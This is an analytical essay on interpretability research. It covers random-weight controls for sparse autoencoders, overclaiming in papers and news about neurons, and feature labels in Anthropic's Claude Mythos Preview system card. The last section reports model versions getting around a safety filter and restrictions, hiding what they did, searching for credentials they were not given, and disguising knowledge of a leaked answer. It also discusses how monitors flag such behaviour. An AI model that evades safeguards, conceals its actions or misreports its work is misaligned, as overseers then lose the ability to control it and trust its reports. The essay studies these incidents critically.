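| Random, trained embeddings | 8 | The word "spectrum" | 0.83 |
| Trained, noise inputs | 16 | Function words, punctuation and sometimes brand names | 0.47 |

The labels for the printed example features from layers 0 to 16, ten per network, have average scores of 0.92 for the trained network, 0.83 for the random one and 0.51 for the noise inputs. Ten features per network are too few to measure the gap between the trained and random networks, but they show that an untrained network can yield features with high-scoring labels.

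A high score doesn't guarantee that the label is right. One feature in the random network scored 0.93 with a label about the token "ol", yet all five examples printed beside it are words such as "undaunted", "haunted" and "headhunted". In the trained network, a feature labelled as words starting with "Re" scored 0.96, though its examples are names like Kreep and Kreiger. Heap and colleagues also tried autoencoders too small to reconstruct the model's activity well, and the labels still scored about as well as before.

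### Why a random network has readable features

A random network scrambles a given input the same way each time. The word "record" always enters as the same list of numbers, so it leaves a consistent trace that an autoencoder can find. The noise inputs removed this consistency, which explains why their scores fell to chance.

Heap and colleagues put the point mathematically. Suppose that the input $x$ mixes together a few active items from a long list $z$, such as the words and topics present in a text:

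$$x = Dz + \text{noise}$$

Here $D$ is the matrix that does the mixing. If a layer multiplies the input by random weights $W$, the result is

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\,\text{noise}$$

$Wx$ has the same form as $x$, with the same mostly-zero list $z$ and a different mixing matrix, so an autoencoder that could recover the items from $x$ may also recover them from $Wx$. Real networks do more than multiply by a matrix, but in small experiments the output of a random network still had this kind of structure, and sometimes more of it than the input. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mainly preserve the structure of text or add some of their own.

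The features in trained and random networks differed in a way that the average score did not reflect. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as would be expected if those layers represented more abstract concepts. In random networks it stayed low because most features responded to only one or a few tokens, and such features are the easiest to label. In the largest model, only the trained version had features that both responded to many different tokens and had labels that predicted their activity well.

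The experiment shows that the average label score is not good evidence of learning, but some features in a trained model may still reflect what it learned. An early version of the paper suggested that autoencoders offer "limited insights into the computational structure" of a model. The revised version explicitly states that the result does not imply this about trained models. The revision is right, since the data on token spread show an effect of training.

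In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the autoencoder instead. In one version, each feature's direction stayed at its random starting value while the rest of the autoencoder learned. In another, each direction could move only a limited distance from that value. The restricted autoencoders scored close to ordinary ones on how well labels predicted activity (0.87 against 0.90), how well single features tracked known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and targeted edits to the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

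Calling the second version "random" is a slight overstatement, because a direction could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. A companion experiment supports the same point without that problem. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activity from 3,200 known patterns, some common and some rare, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. Each accounted for about 71 percent of the variation in the activity, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true patterns, and the fourth recovered 43 percent. They found almost exclusively the most common patterns. If autoencoders behave this way on real models, they are most likely to miss rare patterns, which may include the ones that matter for safety.

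### A statistical test against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* opens with its own version of the dead salmon experiment. Méloux and colleagues gave BERT random weights, ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it, and looked for activity that correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. They found some when they did not correct for multiple comparisons. A simple probe trained on the same activity also predicted sentiment better than chance.

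They regard this as the easy case, because the standard correction removes the stray correlations. It is harder to deal with a result that is far too strong to be chance but no stronger than a random network would give. The test they propose for this begins with some measure of success, such as a probe's accuracy, on the trained network. The researcher then repeats the whole analysis on $B$ random copies and calculates

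$$p=\frac{1+\text{number of random copies that do at least as well}}{B+1}$$

With 20 copies, none of which matches the trained network, $p$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05.

They tried the test on three kinds of probe. For sentiment, every layer of trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random copies. This is probably because words like "awful" leave a consistent trace in any network, trained or not. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random copies, and by much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of a small Pythia model. The random copies did fairly well too, because they kept the trained model's embeddings, which already carried some geographic information. By the final layers, the trained model was clearly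 better.

The sentiment result is weaker than it looks. With 20 random copies, if just one happens to match the trained network, $p$ rises to 2/21, or about 0.10, which counts as a failure. The trained network's lead over the random copies was also larger in later layers. It would be an overclaim to say that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, but the usual probe accuracy isn't good evidence that it learned something.

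### When several explanations pass

Méloux and colleagues call the random-weights test a low bar. They think the deeper problem is non-identifiability, which better statistics won't fix. More data reduces random error, and comparison with random networks catches many claims that misstate what was measured, such as a claim that a network computes something when a probe has only shown that it can be decoded. Neither helps researchers choose between two explanations that pass the same tests.

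They make this precise by treating an explanation as a simplified model that has to answer questions about the network, such as what it would output if somebody silenced a given component. The error of an explanation $e$ is

$$L(e)=\text{average over questions } q \text{ of } D\big(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q\big)$$

where $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. The evidence identifies an explanation only if no other explanation has an error as low. When several tie, a researcher ought to report all of them, but in practice usually reports whichever one the method happened to return.

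Ties between explanations have two main causes. With probes and autoencoders, many descriptions can predict the same activity, so researchers can rule some out by allowing only simpler explanations. With ablation and patching, the problem is redundancy, and the remedy is to ask harder questions, usually with more targeted interventions. Asking fewer questions never breaks a tie, since an explanation that answers all of them perfectly will also answer any smaller set perfectly.

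*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports that exhaustive searches of tiny networks, like the team's earlier one on exclusive-or, find incompatible explanations for random networks too. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Sutter and colleagues of causal abstraction, the method the team had used to match algorithms to places in the exclusive-or network. Causal abstraction is among the more demanding tests in the field, but it can also produce explanations for random networks. If researchers can choose a flexible enough mapping between the algorithm and the network, the network can pass the test without implementing the algorithm.

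One objection is that these are early problems that better methods will fix. Méloux and colleagues reply that the fixes so far, such as limiting how complex a probe may be, are mostly statistical controls that researchers invented one at a time. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. This is sensible, and the same exemption makes weak reverse inference acceptable in neuroscience.

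### Features that change with the autoencoder

The features an autoencoder finds in a model depend a lot on how the autoencoder is set up, which they shouldn't if they are the model's real parts. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, an Anthropic study, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained autoencoders of several sizes on the same activity from a one-layer language model. With 512 features, one responded to base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. With 4,096 features, three did, and with 16,384, many more did. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters, another mainly to digits, and the third responded more to strings that decode into ordinary text.

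The larger autoencoder's splits followed real distinctions, but "the base64 feature" referred to something different at each autoencoder size. Someone who monitored only the letter feature would have missed a lot of base64, and a company that monitors "the deception feature" could miss a lot of deception in the same way.

Bricken and colleagues conjecture that there is an ideal set of features, which small autoencoders summarize and large ones approach. However, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that autoencoders of the same size learned different features when only the random starting values changed. In an autoencoder with about 131,000 features, trained on one part of Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent of the features appeared again from a different start. An older type of autoencoder was more stable than the newer type.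 Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up a model's activity, not a list of the parts the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Leask and colleagues as evidence that autoencoders fail to represent a model's computations faithfully.

Bricken and colleagues trained two copies of their small model from different random starts and matched each feature in one with its closest counterpart in the other. The typical pair had a correlation of 0.72, compared with 0.46 for individual neurons. Some features, including those for Arabic script and DNA sequences, reached about 0.9. So it is reasonable to think that some features reflect something stable about what language models learn, and that many others depend on the autoencoder.

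### What survives the controls

Proponents of sparse autoencoders ran a random-weights control before their critics did. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the weights of their trained model, and the autoencoder again found many features that responded to single tokens, such as "file" and "nature". It also found features that fired on seemingly arbitrary bits of computer code or mathematical typesetting, which the researchers couldn't sensibly describe. They concluded that training had created structure beyond what was in the text. They judged their own method by eye, but Heap and colleagues' later measurements of token spread in much larger models pointed the same way.

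Bricken and colleagues' better argument is about how features affect the model's output. An autoencoder learns from activity at one point in a model and gets no information about what later parts do with that activity. If a feature that responds to DNA sequences also makes the model more likely to write DNA, that match can't come from the text alone. The team found such matches for DNA, base64, Arabic and Hebrew. Turning the DNA feature off made the model worse at predicting DNA sequences, and holding a feature at a high value made the model write the corresponding kind of text. As a broader check, they asked Claude to predict from a feature's label which tokens the feature would make more likely. Claude was right 74 percent of the time for features and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

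This is much stronger evidence than a label score, but it comes from a single-layer model, where features act on the output almost directly. In a large model, a feature's effects pass through many later layers.

A random-weights control can also lead researchers to dismiss a feature that the trained model uses. If a random network has a feature for the word "record", finding one in a trained model is not evidence of learning, but the trained model may well depend on it. Testing whether it does requires intervening on the feature.

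Some comparisons are more informative than a fully random network, and Méloux and colleagues list several that take little compute even for large models. Randomizing one block of layers tests whether a finding depends on that block, and a partly trained copy can show when in training the finding appeared. But a feature labelled "deception" could pass all of these tests and still respond to stories about liars rather than to lies the model is telling. Training would produce either kind of feature, so researchers also need to compare honest answers about deceit with deceptive answers about other topics.

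## How claims grow between the experiment and the headline

Most people who rely on a localization claim never see the experiment behind it, only an abstract, a company's blog post or a news story. At each step, someone can make the claim a little stronger without meaning to mislead anyone. In 2026, two teams tried to measure how often this happens in researchers' own papers.

### Matching the verb to the method

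Joshi and colleagues, who sort causal evidence into association, intervention and counterfactuals, checked whether authors choose words that fit the level their experiments reach. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of AI models, published between 2021 and 2026, and scored the method and the wording of each claim separately:

| Level | Methods that reach it | Wording that implies it |
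|---|---|---|
| 1. Association | Probing, recording what activates a feature | "correlates with", "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| 2. Intervention | Ablation, patching, steering, editing weights | "causally affects", "mediates", "is sufficient for" |
| 3. Counterfactual | Tests that a part is necessary, or the only one | "encodes", "computes", "stores", "the circuit" |

Each claim then got a gap score:

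$$\text{gap}=\max(0,\ \text{wording level}-\text{method level})$$

Suppose a researcher trains a probe to read a verb's tense from a model's sixth layer. The claim that tense "is decodable from" the layer has a gap of 0, and the claim that the layer "encodes" tense has a gap of 2. If a researcher patches some attention heads and calls them "the circuit" for a task, the gap is 1, because patching shows that those heads can change the answer, but "the" implies that nothing else does the same job.

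Of the 185 claims that the team could score, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of 1 and 23 had a gap of 2. This means readers could take 53.5 percent of the claims as stronger than the evidence. The rate was 53 percent both in abstracts and elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain it. The average rate was highest in papers that search for circuits, at 64 percent, and lowest in applied papers, at 35 percent. The applied rate is probably lower because engineers tend to report whether a monitor worked, not what goes on inside the model.

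More accurate wording is usually available. Joshi and colleagues describe an unnamed paper that used causal tracing and weight editing. The paper says in some places that the model "stores" facts, and in another that certain components "mediate" its factual predictions. The claim about mediation is the most that those methods can establish.

A gap doesn't mean the finding is wrong. Another of their unnamed examples uses the phrase "fully reverse-engineering" an algorithm, which is stronger than its methods justify, yet several groups have replicated the result. The team asks readers not to cite the 53.5 percent as evidence that the field's findings are untrustworthy. They scored "may encode" the same as "encodes" and ignored qualifications elsewhere in a paper, because they wanted to know what a hurried reader might conclude. They also note that "the circuit" is sometimes just a name for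 the circuit the authors found. If the 12 claims whose gap rested only on such conventions are counted as having no gap, the rate falls to 47 percent.

The scoring is a bigger source of uncertainty. Claude Opus 4.5, an AI model, did most of it under human supervision. Seven models, including Claude Opus 4.5, then scored all the claims again from fixed instructions. Their gap rates ranged from 34 to 66 percent, and Claude Opus 4.5's rate this time was 42 percent. All seven agreed on the wording level for only about a third of the claims. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, agreement about wording was 0.56, below the 0.6 that the team had set in advance as substantial agreement. Agreement about methods was 0.66.

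Even Joshi and colleagues classify "encodes" inconsistently. Their scoring guide puts it at level 3, but their checklist for authors gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. By the checklist's standard, the probe researcher who wrote "encodes" would have no gap. It is safe to conclude that researchers often use wording that outsiders could take as a stronger causal claim, but the "about half" figure depends heavily on who does the scoring and how.

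### Assumptions that authors leave out

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked at the identification assumptions that authors omit, which are the things that must be true for an experiment to support a causal claim. Researchers who patch a model's activity, for example, assume that the patch does not work through a dormant pathway, as it did in Makelov and colleagues' tiny network. Researchers who steer a model with a feature often assume that the autoencoder found the model's real parts and not just one of many equally good ways to divide up its activity.

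A patch can greatly change a model's answer even if the assumption is false, so a large effect is not evidence for the assumption. Lin and Liu found that authors often report the effect without stating the assumption. They call this "validation metric substitution".

One coder first examined ten papers the team had picked by hand, including *Towards Monosemanticity* and Makelov and colleagues' study. None had a section on identification assumptions. Six partly discussed them, and four stated none. No paper tested an assumption in a way that could have proved it false, though three partly analyzed what would follow if one failed. Eight fully or partly substituted a validation score for an assumption. The other two were critiques of existing methods, whose authors had a particular reason to distinguish validation scores from assumptions.

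Lin and Liu borrowed the idea of a section on assumptions from econometrics, where authors routinely state the assumptions behind a causal claim. Machine learning has no such tradition, which makes the absence of this section from ten papers less damning.

Two people then coded 30 papers independently and again found no dedicated section. This adds little, because they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, and could hardly have found a section in the main text. They also disagreed a lot. The usual measure of agreement between two coders, Cohen's kappa, corrects for lucky matches:

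$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}$$

The coders agreed on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions 57 percent of the time, compared with about 42 percent expected by chance, for a kappa of 0.26. They agreed on whether its authors had substituted a score for an assumption 77 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent by chance, for a kappa of 0.43. They found this substitution in 19 or 26 of the 30 papers, depending on how one settles the disagreements. Lin and Liu argue that the low agreement on disclosure supports their case, since clear statements would have been easy to recognize. They may be right, but vague coding rules would produce the same disagreement.

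The kind of method seemed to matter. By the stricter count, authors made the substitution in all six papers on sparse autoencoders but in only two of the seven on activation patching. Lin and Liu think published critiques have made people who use patching more careful. The numbers are small, but it would be good news if researchers wrote more cautiously about a method once someone had shown how it can fail.

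### A proposed disclosure rule

Lin and Liu want conferences to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. The abstract states whether the paper makes a causal claim or only reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, the abstract names the strategy that supports it.
3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each main assumption, the authors test it, show how the results would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
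5. The authors discuss what remains of their conclusions if the main assumptions fail.

They apply this to the well-known paper "Interpretability in the Wild", which identified a circuit in GPT-2 for working out which of two people received an object. The paper would have had to state that the circuit included every route by which the model does the task, that patching did not activate parallel routes, and that its score captured the behaviour of interest. Reviewers could then have asked about parallel routes before publication, whereas Makelov and colleagues raised the issue only afterwards.

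One objection to the rule is that interpretability is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that engineers can avoid causal language. Others might call the rule premature in such a young field, but it only requires authors to state the assumptions their experiments already rely on, not to adopt a particular theory of causation. A more practical worry is that authors will paste in the same paragraph every time. Lin and Liu answer that reviewers should learn to tell real assumptions from boilerplate, which is a lot to ask of busy people.

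The checklist from Joshi and colleagues asks authors to write down what their claim applies to "and not beyond", such as one small model and one rule of English grammar. A line like that might help outsiders more than a numbered section deep in the paper, because a journalist is more likely to repeat it.

Neither team tested what readers conclude from the wording. The experiments on how brain research persuades readers make it plausible that they misread it, but the participants in those experiments were not reading about language model internals.

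### A working hypothesis about neurons

In October 2026, one claim about neurons grew quickly as other people repeated it. On the 15th, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words that he labelled "informal" and "a working hypothesis". From what he called preliminary audits of the open language model Qwen3-32B, he estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles (positive and negative activations) have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs. He and his colleagues do not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

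A long note explains that these numbers are rough, since they depend on the layer, the threshold below which activations are ignored, and what counts as one thing. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several related ones depends on whether the weak responses are counted. The team's software also flagged some of this neuron's activity as unrelated to the ship. Often the neuron was detecting that the word "boat" was about to appear, which the software missed because it looked only at the preceding text.

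In small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata estimates that about 97 percent of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, counting only strong activations. He would have preferred not to give an overall number, but early reviewers felt lost without one.

The title includes none of this caution and makes an unqualified claim about neural networks in general. The summary below it is nearly as bold, claiming that researchers can now understand most neurons "in models up to trillions of parameters". A journalist could quote those lines accurately without conveying the caution.

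### Where the 99 percent came from

The next morning, DeepTech's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* ("Is AI about to crack AI's black box?", 2026) brought the essay to Chinese readers. According to the rest of the headline, a former OpenAI researcher has found that the functions of 90 percent of neurons can be explained. The headline omits the model's name and the word "preliminary", and it applies the figure to neurons instead of poles. If 90 percent of poles have one job, and a neuron's two poles are independent, only 81 percent of neurons (0.9 × 0.9) have a single job at each pole, and even those neurons may have two different jobs, one for each pole.

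The headline isn't simply inflated, though. Cammarata's estimates imply that he and his colleagues understand 96 to 98 percent of poles to some degree, so a headline about what they can explain could have used a higher number. The article also warned that nobody had independently reproduced the results, that understanding single neurons is far from understanding a whole model, and that some evidence still supported superposition (the overlapping of concepts).

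That evening, Leiphone published an article with a much stronger headline, *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (2026). The headline begins "Everything overturned!" and announces that AI is not a black box and that 99 percent of neurons are clearly visible. Sina, one of China's largest news portals, republished the article under the same headline.

The 99 percent figure comes from a different experiment in the essay, on a different kind of network. Early interpretability researchers closely studied InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014, but could make sense of almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Cammarata trained a network of similar size on the same images, using a modern design called ConvNeXt, and found 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. The text of the Leiphone article reports this correctly, but the headline applies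 a figure for one layer of an image model to AI as a whole.

| Where it appeared | Figure | What it was about |
|---|---|---|
| Essay, on language models | About 90% | Poles with one main job in Qwen3-32B |
| Essay, on image models | 99–100% | Easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of one redesigned network |
| DeepTech's headline | 90% | Neurons with functions that can be explained, no model named |
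| Leiphone's headline | 99% | Neurons that are clearly visible, in AI generally |

A headline can be catchy without overclaiming. Van Rooyen (2026) used "may" to hedge the title of an article for the South African site TechCentral, *AI's black box may not be so black after all*. According to its summary line, local experts regard the findings as unverified.

### Praise and criticism at third hand

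MIT Technology Review interviewed Cammarata and collected reactions to the essay, which the site Newsroom America summarized in *Media Monitor* (2026). One researcher called the essay a major moment in the history of science, and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Leiphone attributes the first remark to an OpenAI researcher who posts as "roon". The magazine linked the excitement to a summer in which AI agents had escaped containment and caused trouble on the public internet, which made companies eager for better ways to oversee their models.

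Other researchers were less impressed. Chris Potts of Stanford University reportedly thought the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of the best models' inner workings, and objected that the essay would give outsiders an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it changed the big picture much.

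The criticisms also changed as they were retold. On 19 October, Newsroom America wrote that MIT Technology Review had reported that Potts said the essay was little more than a hunch. The next day, the same site published another article, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) lists the previous day's summary as its only source. It dropped the attribution to MIT Technology Review and wrote only that Potts "said" it, which made a paraphrase of a paraphrase look like something the site had heard directly.

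Nanda's view also sounds quite different depending on where one reads it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) has a subheading in which he objects that Cammarata stretches the word "readable" too far, and it adds that "the fight is public". Someone can find the work interesting, think it changes little and still object to one of its words, but a reader of the subheading would expect a much angrier dispute.

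Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right, since a person can name nearly every part of an engine without being able to explain why it stalls. There is no agreed unit for a model's "inner workings", so Hilton's figure is better treated as a judgement of how much work remains than as a measurement.

"Little more than a hunch" seems too harsh for at least some of the work. DeepTech describes a test on 200 randomly chosen neurons. One AI agent described what activates each neuron. Another, which saw only the description, wrote new text that should activate the neuron and similar text that should not. Among the descriptions the researchers could evaluate, 76 percent of the texts meant to activate the neuron did so strongly, compared with 11 percent of the texts meant not to. So the descriptions were good guides to when a neuron fires, though they might leave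 out some of what activates it. The test doesn't establish what the neuron does for the rest of the model.

Cammarata agreed that some people had taken the claims too far. He told MIT Technology Review that the reported result was not a full solution and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

### Goodfire's commercial interest

Some people making and repeating these claims had money at stake. OpenAI and Goodfire discussed an acquisition or a partnership, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*. During the talks, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it benefits if customers and investors believe models are easy to understand.

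Goodfire was already optimistic about interpretability before it had this argument. Its *on optimism for interpretability* cited sparse autoencoders and related tools as current methods for breaking a model's activity into readable features. Cammarata now argues that researchers can study neurons directly without such tools. Readers can reasonably be a little wary when a company reaches the same hopeful conclusion by a new route. But Cammarata's essay undercuts methods that Goodfire had presented as promising, which a purely promotional essay would probably have avoided. The best check is whether people outside the company find the same thing.

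### Narrower findings about neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues, in the 2026 conference paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are "as sparse a feature basis" as sparse autoencoders. Researchers tracing how a model produces an answer therefore need about as few neurons as autoencoder features. This supports the practical part of Cammarata's case, that researchers can work with neurons directly. It doesn't show whether each of those neurons has one job, because a small set of neurons can still include some that have several.

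On 10 November, Goodfire published the essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote. The paper describes neurons as "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable". Other people can measure these properties, so the claim is easier to check than "clean". The paper also compares neurons with random directions in the model's activity, much as other researchers compare trained networks with random ones. One of its examples is a neuron that responds to Colorado and, rarely, does something connected with tornadoes.

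Two weeks later, Shone and Dunlap published an Anthropic study that answered three common objections to working with neurons: that one neuron fires on unrelated inputs, that the meaning of activity changes from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons. They tested their ideas by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

Their figure for how often a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once, about 1 percent or less, is easy to confuse with Cammarata's 90 percent. A neuron that contributes one concept in a sentence about cooking and an unrelated one in a sentence about law would pass their test, because it never adds both together. Cammarata's estimate is about whether a pole has one main job across everything that activates it, so such a neuron might count against his figure. A headline that combined the two figures into "99 percent of neurons have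 one meaning" would misreport both studies.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so the second objection is weaker than researchers had thought. They accept that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. If this holds more widely, a fact may have no single location in the model, but researchers might still be able to work out how the model recalls it.

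### Overclaimed pessimism

Cammarata is partly correcting his own earlier work. In 2019 he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They published it in 2020 as an example of superposition, on the theory that the network stored the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now writes that no later neuron reads that combination. He never saw another such circuit and knows of nobody who has published one. According to Leiphone, the new explanation is that the "dog neurons" detect symmetrical things that face the camera, as many cars and dogs do in photographs.

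The field's most famous mixed neuron, also from InceptionV1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Cammarata's reanalysis suggests that it detects a V shape. Foxes' faces and some flames activate it too, and round shapes suppress it. He and his colleagues had assumed that human categories, such as "cat" and "car", were the right ones for describing the network.

People also exaggerated what the early numbers meant. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used GPT-4 to write short explanations of neurons in the much smaller GPT-2. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half of the variation in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent. A neuron could fail this test because it mixed unrelated concepts or because GPT-4 explained it poorly. Even DeepTech's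 careful article goes straight from the 1.7 percent to saying that most neurons seemed to handle several unrelated concepts.

These beliefs influenced what researchers worked on. In July 2024, a contributor to Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread recalled that a year earlier they would have called superposition the most important open problem in the field. Researchers put a great deal of effort into using sparse autoencoders to untangle it. If Cammarata is right, some of that effort went into untangling superposition in networks that had little of it.

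Pessimism about superposition had support beyond one circuit, however. Researchers have demonstrated superposition in small artificial networks, and there are theoretical reasons to expect it. The Alignment Forum post also explains why finding a clear function for each neuron would not rule it out. The post distinguishes polysemanticity, the observation that one neuron responds to several unrelated things, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. A network whose neurons each had a clear function could still use combinations of them to represent further concepts. Cammarata leaves open whether this happens.

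His most direct test of superposition was to shrink one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrain the network. If networks combine unrelated features in the same neuron when they have too few neurons, each of those ten should have responded to a mix of unrelated things. Instead they responded to broader categories, such as curves and rings in general rather than curves at one particular angle. This is good evidence about that layer of that image model. A language model must represent a far greater variety of things, so it might behave differently when it has too few neurons.

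Potts, who dismissed the essay as a hunch, has also criticized his colleagues' pessimism. In *Methodological disaster zone*, he observes that interpretability researchers declared their field in crisis, while researchers in post-training, which refines a model after its main training, went through similar events and kept working.

An IBTimes UK headline reported the new view but overstated the old one, describing Cammarata as the researcher who "helped prove AI was a tangled black box". The best-known examples he helped publish in 2020 came from one image model, and he now thinks he misread them.

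## Feature labels in Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview system card

Feature labels also appear in system cards, the documents in which AI developers report how they tested a new model and assessed its safety. In April 2026, Anthropic published one for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release to the public. The *System Card* (2026) describes rare incidents in which early versions of the model got around a restriction to finish a task and then hid what they had done. The researchers found that features associated with concealment, strategic manipulation and avoiding suspicion were active during these incidents. They took this as a sign that the early versions "were aware their actions were deceptive", even where the model's output and written reasoning left this unclear.

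Where the writing is unclear, that claim depends entirely on what the researchers saw inside the model. The strength of that evidence depends on how they chose the labels and how often the same features are active when nothing is wrong.

### How a pattern became "strategic manipulation"

Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on activity from one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. The researchers listed concepts to look for, including deception, distress and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). An automated pipeline built pairs of texts in which only one text involved a given concept, and the researchers used these pairs to find matching features. They also added features they had noticed while reading transcripts of bad behaviour.

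The card illustrates a labelled feature with the passages that activate it most strongly and the words it makes the model more likely to write. Both are sensible grounds for a label, but the strongest passages don't show what activates the feature more weakly. Cammarata's Titanic neuron, for example, had weaker responses to related things. Similarly, a "strategic manipulation" feature might respond most to scheming and somewhat less to any planning that takes other people's reactions into account, such as working out how to be tactful.

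The researchers also used an activation verbalizer, an earlier version of Mythos Preview trained to describe the model's activity at a single token in ordinary language. Anthropic warns that a verbalizer may make up details, but it treats repeated mentions of a concept, especially across several tokens, as "solid evidence" that the activity represents that concept.

### Which transcripts the researchers read

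Nobody can read every transcript from a training run, so Anthropic used the features to choose some:

1. The researchers periodically sampled transcripts from post-training.
2. For each transcript, they recorded the highest value that each feature reached.
3. They flagged the transcript if that value was in the 99th percentile of a comparison set.
4. A pipeline that used Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. It discarded groups in which a feature was active for an uninteresting reason, such as the model reading about the concept or writing fiction.
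5. The researchers narrowed the remaining groups to those with notable or worrying behaviour, and read the most worrying themselves.

Because the threshold is relative, about 1 percent of transcripts like those in the comparison set will pass it for any given feature, even if none of them contains deception. With 50 independent features, about 39 percent would pass for at least one. Long transcripts are also more likely to pass because each feature has more chances to spike.

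None of this is a problem when features are used to find transcripts worth reading. In one flagged transcript, the model searched for files about how its work would be scored and eventually found them. A reader can judge that behaviour without knowing what the "strategic manipulation" feature means. Using features this way is the weak form of reverse inference, in which an activation is a reason to investigate. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that it found this way, but it never trained the model directly on feature activity.

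The published examples are poor evidence for the labels. Researchers examined only transcripts with both high activity in the feature and suspicious behaviour, so it is unsurprising that the two occur together in the card. Circular selection caused a similar problem in brain imaging. Testing whether the "strategic manipulation" feature goes with manipulation would require transcripts chosen without regard to either.

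### Selectivity and base rates

Anthropic does not report how selective the concealment and manipulation features are. The discarded groups show that harmless text can activate such features strongly enough to pass the threshold, but Anthropic does not report how many groups the pipeline discarded.

For a different tool, Anthropic did publish figures that give an idea of selectivity. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which the company published on the same day as the card, describes monitors that read what Mythos Preview writes, including its reasoning. One of them, which runs on the older model Claude Opus 4.6, had these results:

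| What the monitor read | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Reasoning from stealthy attempts at a secret side task | 96% |
| Artificial examples of misaligned reasoning | 72% |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 1.2% |

The monitor flagged the two kinds of bad reasoning 80 and 60 times as often as it flagged ordinary traffic. Although these figures are rough and come from artificial tests, they can help someone decide how far to trust the monitor, and nobody can calculate equivalent figures for the feature labelled "concealment".

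Even a monitor this selective produces mostly false alarms when the behavior it looks for is rare. Anthropic found clear cover-ups in fewer than one in a million transcripts from Claude Code, its coding tool. If a monitor caught every cover-up and flagged 1.2 percent of everything else, a million transcripts would produce at most about one correct flag and about 12,000 false ones. Anthropic therefore filters the flags again and has researchers read about 50 transcripts a week.

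The two cover-ups that the card examines in detail are different, because most readers would suspect concealment without hearing about any features. In one, the model described its own plan as "sneaky". In the other, it had accidentally seen the answer to a problem and wrote that the range around its estimate should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The features may add something, but it is hard to tell how much, since they could be activating on the same suspicious words.

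### When the text looks innocent

The features would add the most information where nothing in the text suggests concealment. The system card describes one case close to this. A safety filter blocked the model, which agreed that the block was right and then planned a way around it. Features related to evasion and secrecy were active while it wrote the plan, though the plan mentioned neither.

This is some evidence that the features respond to more than vocabulary. But the verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the features track the fact that the model is getting around a check, "but not that it thinks circumvention is wrong". This careful reading is hard to reconcile with the claim about awareness. If secrecy features can be active while the model considers its actions legitimate, their activity elsewhere can't establish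 that the model knew it was being deceptive.

In another session, the model searched for login credentials that nobody had given it. Anthropic was again careful in its claims, reporting signs that the model represented its actions as risky but no "clear evidence that the model knew its actions were explicitly wrong".

In the session with the leaked answer, no worrying features were active when the model wrote the search that exposed the answer. Once the answer appeared, features associated with cheating and privileged information became strongly active. The task was the same before and after, so the features were not just responding to its general subject. Anthropic also took the absence of worrying features during the search as a sign that the model had exposed the answer by accident.

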